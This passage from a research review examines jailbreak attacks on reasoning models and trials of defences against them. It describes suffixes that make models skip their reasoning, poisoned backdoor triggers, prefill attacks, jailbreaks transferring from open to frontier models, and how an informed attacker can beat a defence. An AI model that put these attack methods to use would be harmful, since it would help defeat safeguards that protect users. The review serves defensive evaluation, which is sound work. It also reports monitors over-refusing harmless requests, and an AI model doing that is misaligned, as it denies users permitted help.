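Attackers also differ greatly in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. The average success rate therefore understates what the best attackers can do.

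Each of these tests gives one overall result per model, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from reasoning. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would help, but only if nothing else changed. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 with reasoning on, on Moonshot's own servers with a filter, and with reasoning off, on another company's servers without a filter. If the model complied more often in the second configuration, any of the three differences could be responsible.

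### Separating a model from its filters

Filters cause the same problem in most tests of closed models. Suppose a filter misses a given kind of attack with probability f, and the model complies with the attacks that get through with probability m. The tester sees only the product:

break rate = f × m

A break rate of 1% could occur because a filter blocks 99% of attacks on a model that always complies, or because an unfiltered model complies 1% of the time. In the first case, an attack that disabled the model's safety reasoning would not change the measured rate.

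According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 responds in place of Claude Fable 5 when a query touches on certain sensitive topics. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the requests that interest jailbreak testers are likely to trigger it, so a test of Fable 5 is partly a test of Opus 4.8 and of the filter that redirects queries to it.

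Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the next version, Fable 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful break in the card's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Fable 5.1 may be very good at refusing, or the filter may have sent nearly all the dangerous requests elsewhere, leaving Fable 5.1 few chances to fail.

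Anthropic is unusually well placed to tell these explanations apart because it also offers Claude Fable's underlying model to vetted users as Claude Mythos, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this is still the case in the current version. Running the same attacks on both would show how much the stricter safeguards add, though Mythos's remaining safeguards would still obscure the model's own refusals. Anthropic has published a similar comparison of the two models' usefulness. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, and paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards.

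Rankings that include both open and closed models usually compare different things. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and open-weight models locally, without filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker could get from each, but a closed model can rank above an open one because of its filter, even if the model itself is no better at refusing harmful requests.

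### Patches and the choice of requests

Closed models can also change after a test. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 before its release and found its protection against weapons-related misuse stronger than o3's, but still bypassed all its real-time safeguards. OpenAI addressed the weakness before launch, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

Anthropic patched Fable 5 after release. A jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls, and by July 2026 a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about. FAR.AI published its leaderboard four weeks later, so Fable 5's strong result there may partly reflect the patch.

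Attackers can look for new techniques where the company whose model they are targeting can't watch them. A guest on the September 2026 CyberScoop podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* said that some jailbreaks found on small open-weight models had then worked on frontier systems. The suffixes that make models skip their reasoning have so far transferred only within the DeepSeek family, but other jailbreaks evidently transfer more widely.

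Finally, a compliance rate depends on which requests the testers choose. Artificial Analysis limits the harmful requests in its index to those that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. Clear-cut requests make scoring more reliable, but they are the easiest for a model to recognise. OpenAI's researchers found that extra reasoning helped least where the rules were unclear, and an index built on clear-cut cases would not measure that weakness.

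## Trials of defences

In trials of a single defence, researchers run the same attacks on the same model with and without it. This can show whether the defence stopped an attack, whereas tests of finished products rarely show which safeguard was responsible.

### Training a model to resume its reasoning

Reasoning models have probably seen few training examples in which the writer closes an empty reasoning block, then goes back and starts to reason. Zhu and colleagues supplied such examples in a defence they call thinking recovery alignment. Each example begins with an empty block and part of an answer, breaks off, then opens a new block, reasons in full and answers properly. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on a mix of these and normal examples.

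The skip rate fell from 100% to 71.2% under the template edit and to 76.8% under the suffix attack. Since the edited template always supplies an empty block, the model must have reopened its reasoning later in the other 28.8% of replies, as it was trained to do. The paper reports no accuracy figures for the retrained model, so we can't tell whether this late reasoning restored its accuracy.

The defence hardly worked against the backdoor. The skip rate was still 98.2%, and even that small fall may not be real. The three rates after training match whole numbers of MATH-500 problems (356, 384 and 491 out of 500), which suggests they were measured on that set. Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues report that the backdoored 1.5B model had a skip rate of 97.6% on MATH-500 before any defence.

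A trained-in trigger can survive because the recovery examples don't contain it. Let x be a question, t the trigger, and e an empty block followed by the start of an answer. The two kinds of training then raise different probabilities:

recovery training raises p(resume reasoning | x, e)

backdoor training raises p(finish the answer | x + t, e)

A model can fit both the backdoor examples and the recovery examples by resuming its reasoning unless the trigger t is present. The backdoor training has already taught it to make that distinction, because the poisoned and clean examples differ only in the trigger and the missing reasoning trace. Nobody trained the model to stop reasoning after a nonsense suffix, so the recovery examples have less to overcome in that case. The order of training may also matter, but the researchers don't report it. If they planted the backdoor after the recovery training,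 it could have overwritten the defence.

The recovery examples might also teach the model to write more empty blocks, because each example begins with one. Leaving those first tokens out of the training loss would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they did.

They also tested the defence only on skipped reasoning, not on harmful requests. Restoring the trace could make DeepSeek's models less safe on such requests, because Jiang and colleagues found that these models refused far more often with an empty trace.

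### Stopping the reasoning when it turns risky

Monitoring of Thought, also by Zhu and colleagues, uses that tendency. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, first screens the user's request. If it flags the request as unsafe, the system inserts an empty reasoning block and the reasoning model answers directly. Otherwise the reasoning begins, and the same model checks the trace every 200 tokens. If it flags the trace as risky, the system inserts the closing delimiter to end the reasoning.

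The attack and the defence both rely on the model treating a closing delimiter as the end of its reasoning, whoever inserted it. The model then answers without the rest of the trace. This helps an attacker on hard mathematics problems, because the answer will often be wrong, and helps a defender on harmful requests, because DeepSeek's models will usually refuse them.

The table shows harmful-compliance rates for DeepSeek's models without and with the monitor.

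| Model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.5% → 1.9% | 86.0% → 10.0% | 44% → 6% |
| 7B | 54.6% → 1.0% | 63.0% → 6.0% | 52% → 8% |
| 14B | 38.7% → 0.0% | 46.5% → 2.0% | 46% → 5% |
| 32B | 34.5% → 0.3% | 46.0% → 4.0% | 41% → 3% |

StrongREJECT's requests are plainly worded, so the first check might have caught nearly all of them, which would make the system little more than an input filter. The researchers also ran a test without the first check, monitoring only the reasoning. They used DeepSeek's newer template, which always opens the trace. The 1.5B model's rate on StrongREJECT was 1.6%, which is evidence that the system does more than filter inputs. However, the monitor still saw the request alongside the trace, so it may have reacted to the request itself.

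Zhu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They report that accuracy on mathematics held steady or rose with monitoring, but in those tests the monitor looked for redundant reasoning instead of risk. The safety monitor's forbidden topics include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, which many harmless questions touch on. In one example they count as a success, the user asked for the plot of a thriller in which an agent defuses a bomb at an airport. The monitor passed the request but then stopped the model's reasoning, and the model refused. The request could be a disguised attack, but a novelist might also send it.

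Monitoring a long trace is also expensive, because the monitor rereads everything written so far at each check. After N checks it has read

200 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 100N(N + 1) tokens

A trace of 10,000 tokens needs 50 checks, in which the monitor reads a total of 255,000 tokens. At the prices the researchers assume, the reasoning costs about 2 cents and the monitoring about 10. The two costs are equal for a trace of around 2,000 tokens. The researchers report overall savings of 41–57% per problem, but this result also comes from the redundancy monitor, which ended the reasoning after an average of three to eight checks. A safety monitor would let a long, harmless trace run to its end, so it would have to make every check.

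The defence may also work less well on other models, because some keep reasoning after the closing delimiter. In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to save tokens by filling the reasoning block with an outline from another model. On samples of 100 problems, two DeepSeek models wrote at most three further closing delimiters per sample, which suggests that they almost never resumed reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote between 38 and 171, depending on the problems and on which model wrote the outline, so a monitor might have to interrupt it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues also report that their outlines improved safety by about 10% on average, so shortening a model's reasoning can make it somewhat safer even without a monitor.

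If a model's reasoning protects it, stopping that reasoning early could make it more likely to give harmful help. Struppek and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful help more often when they ended its reasoning trace soon after a harmful opening. Developers would need to test this defence on their own model before relying on it.

### Redirecting the reasoning

A defender can also redirect a reasoning trace and let it continue. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tested this on six open-weight models that reason about images and text. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored each step from −1 to 1. If a score fell below 0, the system discarded the step, added the words "Wait, think safely" and had the model try again.

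Trying again without the added words rarely helped. The researchers sampled up to 20 alternatives for a step and kept the safest, but its score still stayed below the threshold. With the words added, two samples were enough. If each alternative is safe with probability q, the chance that at least one of k is safe is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, 20 samples give an 18% chance of at least one safe step. If the added words raised q to 70%, two samples would give a 91% chance. These values of q are invented, but they show why raising q can achieve more than drawing more samples.

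Across five of the models, the average harmful-compliance rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, was 63.5% both with and without the defence, and replies took 0.1–0.6 seconds longer. In the three models the researchers examined more closely, steering only the first one to three steps gave nearly all the benefit. This fits Ri and colleagues' evidence that whether a model refuses or complies is often settled early in the trace.

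An empty trace protected these models much less than it protected DeepSeek's in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the average rate only from 44% to 31%, even though GPT-4 judged both the trace and the answer, a method that favours an empty trace. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and attacks, but this result is another reason not to assume that stopping the reasoning makes a model safe.

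Ghosal and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look harmful. But they found that a stricter threshold of 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4%, so unnecessary interventions can reduce accuracy. They chose the added words using samples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested the defence, so the results provide little evidence of how well it works against new kinds of attack.

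Yang's safe thinking intervention adds text to every prompt and needs no classifier. The model reads the added text as the start of its own reasoning, in which it resolves to check whether the request is safe. On AdvBench, the intervention lowered Qwen3-8B's harmful-compliance rate from 9.2% to 0% under adversarial suffixes and from 40.2% to 0% under AutoDAN. Asking the model for a safe answer worked equally well against the suffixes but lowered the AutoDAN rate only to 21.5%.

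The smallest models benefited much less. Under AutoDAN on AdvBench, Qwen3-0.6B's rate stayed at 97%, and that of DeepSeek's 1.5B model fell from 89% to 42%. One reason may be that models don't always follow the added text. With the intervention, explicit safety checks appeared in 69% of traces from the Qwen3 models but only 35% from DeepSeek's small models. Yang reports no tests of over-refusal or general ability, although an instruction to refuse anything unsafe could plausibly affect both.

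### Training safer reasoning into the model

Like deliberative alignment, *RAPO* trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. It aims to make the amount of safety reasoning match the complexity of the request. The model first learns from examples to open its trace with a paragraph about risk. Reinforcement learning then gives it the reward

reward = R(safety paragraph) + G(answer)

R is 1 if the paragraph suits the request, 0 if it is too brief or too long, and −1 if it says nothing about safety. G is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The two are added, so a model that gives a superficial warning and then refuses a complicated attack scores 1, whereas with a fuller assessment it would score 2. A model that writes a suitable paragraph but refuses a harmless request scores 0.

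The table shows results before and after training. In the first two columns lower is better, and in the last two higher is better.

| Model | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, SorryBench with attacks | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | General ability, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 16.6% → 2.7% | 99.2% → 90.4% | 63.0% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 49.5% → 3.7% | 97.6% → 91.2% | 41.9% → 41.1% |
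| DeepSeek 1.5B | 68.7% → 5.6% | 31.2% → 5.7% | 96.0% → 93.6% | 31.2% → 30.3% |

WildJailbreak is a weak test of resistance to new attacks here, because 300 of the training prompts came from WildTeaming, the project that produced WildJailbreak. SorryBench is a better test, and the gains there are also large. The reward for suitable safety reasoning seems to matter, because Qwen3-8B still complied with 38.5% of WildJailbreak's requests when it was trained on the same data with only the reward for its answers.

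*RAPO* describes the defence's effect on harmless requests as solid performance, but Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests rose noticeably, from 0.8% to 9.6%. These requests are written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect and correct a harmful reply partway through. They took replies to a disguised attack, cut them off at random points, and had GPT-5 write a passage that points out the mistake and changes course. They trained the models on 1,500 such cases and 500 general examples, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a safe reply, plus 0.3 if the model had stopped to reflect. A harmful reply after reflection incurred a penalty of 0.3.

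For Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance under the attack used in training fell from 90% to 8%. Under three attacks not used in training, it fell from 57–70% to 3–6%. When the model was trained on each of those three attacks instead, compliance under the original attack was 8–9%. This is good evidence that the defence carries over between attacks, although the four are similar in that each hides a harmful request inside a task the model must work through.

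The training didn't reduce general ability. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.5% to 90.2%, and its replies to harmful requests were only about 2% longer than before. However, the main results don't include an over-refusal rate. Ma and colleagues use XSTest, but they treat it as a set of harmful requests and count refusals as successes, so a model that refused everything would also get their score of 100%.

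The trials also used the same combination of judges to reward the models and to score them. A model can learn to score well with its judges without becoming safer, but this is less likely here because other judges reached similar conclusions about the saved replies. A more serious limit is that both models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are ordinary chat models, so the results don't show how a model with a long, separate reasoning trace would respond to the same training.

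### Protecting the input and output

A company that runs a model can also leave it unchanged and control the text around it. A simple measure is to treat any special token in a user's message as ordinary characters, so that the user can't type a working thought delimiter. This blocks attacks that depend on typed delimiters. It doesn't stop the suffixes that empty the trace, because those contain no delimiters and instead get the model to write them. It also wouldn't stop the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues sent as ordinary text.

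Yang's intervention places a thought delimiter in the prompt, so the same measure would disable it if the company applied the measure afterwards. The company would have to clean the user's message before adding its own text.

Restricting prefilling blocks a much more effective attack. FAR.AI's prefills got most of the large recent models it tested to give harmful help on nearly every request. The restriction can't stop attacks that work through ordinary messages.

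Input filters check text for attacks before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tried one that removes each word in turn and flags it if the rest of the text becomes more predictable. The filter caught nonsense triggers but only 7% of inputs whose trigger was an ordinary phrase.

SmoothLLM disrupts an attack without having to detect it. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Zhu and colleagues tested it with ten copies. Inserting random characters at a rate of 5% cut the suffix attack's skip rate from 100% to 14% for DeepSeek's 1.5B model and from 97% to 4% for the 7B model. They call the reduction moderate, but it is far larger than the reduction from their own recovery training.

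The suffixes are fragile because the search tunes them so precisely. If a suffix has 60 characters and each has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that it survives intact is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

or about 5%. At a 2% rate of change the chance is about 30%. Some damaged suffixes may still work, so these are only rough guides to the skip rate.

The defence runs the model ten times per question, which takes a lot of computation when each run can produce thousands of tokens. The changes could also corrupt a number in the question, and the researchers don't report how accurate the protected models were on clean problems.

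Altering the input can even make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Yang tested a defence that splits words into unusual tokens. It lowered Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance under suffix attacks from 9.2% to 2.5% but raised it under AutoDAN from 40.2% to 74.5%. Most of the rates with defences are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if the tests used 200 requests instead of AdvBench's full 520. A different selection of requests may therefore explain part of the increase.

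An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can catch a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it. It can't detect an attack from a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but a service could check for an empty reasoning trace and rerun the question with a few words of reasoning already in place. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### When the weights are public

Every defence that acts outside the weights fails against an attacker who runs the model, because that person can omit the filters, monitor, steering system and added safety text, type real delimiters, and prefill any reply. Recovery training, *RAPO* and step-by-step reflection remain in the weights, but the attacker can fine-tune them away. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, and each became highly harmful under the attack that worked best on it.

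These outside defences still help companies that build services on open-weight models. Users can't remove the filters, and the company can add new ones after an attack appears. But attackers can download the same model and practise on it in private, with full access to its gradients, before attacking the service.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most trials use attacks that existed before the defence. Let s(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. A trial with an old attack a₀ measures s(a₀, D), but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for the attack that works best against it:

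max s(a, D) ≥ s(a₀, D)

A trial that tests a defence only against old attacks gives a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a defence cuts an old attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, but an attack redesigned to get around the defence succeeds 50% of the time. The measured reduction in the trial is 55 percentage points, but the reduction is only 10 points against an attacker who knows about the defence.

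The attack worked just as reliably after DeepSeek changed its template, once Zhu and colleagues searched for suffixes that targeted the new one. The change might have looked like an effective defence if tested only against suffixes built for the old template.

Zhu and colleagues call their tests of input filters and clean fine-tuning "adaptive", which can mislead because they mean that the defender knows about the attack. To find out how long a defence will last, researchers have to test it against an attacker who knows about the defence.

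| Defence | Effect on harmless requests | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking recovery alignment | Not measured | None reported |
| Monitoring of Thought | Not measured | None reported |
| Early steering | Accuracy on MathVista unchanged, over-refusal not measured | None reported |
| Safe thinking intervention | Not measured | None reported |
| *RAPO* | 2–9 points fewer answered on XSTest | Partial: attacks that adjust to the model's replies |
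| Step-by-step reflection | General ability unchanged or better, no over-refusal rate in the main results | Partial: suppression of the reflection marker |
| Random changes to characters | Not measured | None reported |

*RAPO* tested its defence with PAIR and TAP, two automated attacks in which a language model rewrites a prompt after seeing how the target responds. The trained Qwen3-1.7B complied with none of JailbreakBench's requests when they were made directly, but with 17% under PAIR and 19% under TAP. The attacking model was a copy of Qwen3-1.7B without the defence training, and a stronger one might have done better. The attacks also didn't use any information about how the defence works.

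Ma and colleagues prevented their model from writing the special token that introduces a reflection. Harmful compliance under the attack used in training rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%, so the defence doesn't depend on that token. They also tested attacks that the model had not trained on. When the prompt contained 16 examples of harmful replies, the original model complied every time and the trained model complied 28% of the time. However, an attacker who can block tokens could probably also prefill the reply or change the weights.

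A harder test of *RAPO* would empty the reasoning trace, where the trained model writes its safety paragraph. The model might still refuse, because the training also rewards safe answers, but *RAPO* doesn't report such a test. The choice of attack can matter a lot. In Struppek and colleagues' tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an opening tailored to that model succeeded far more often than general ones.
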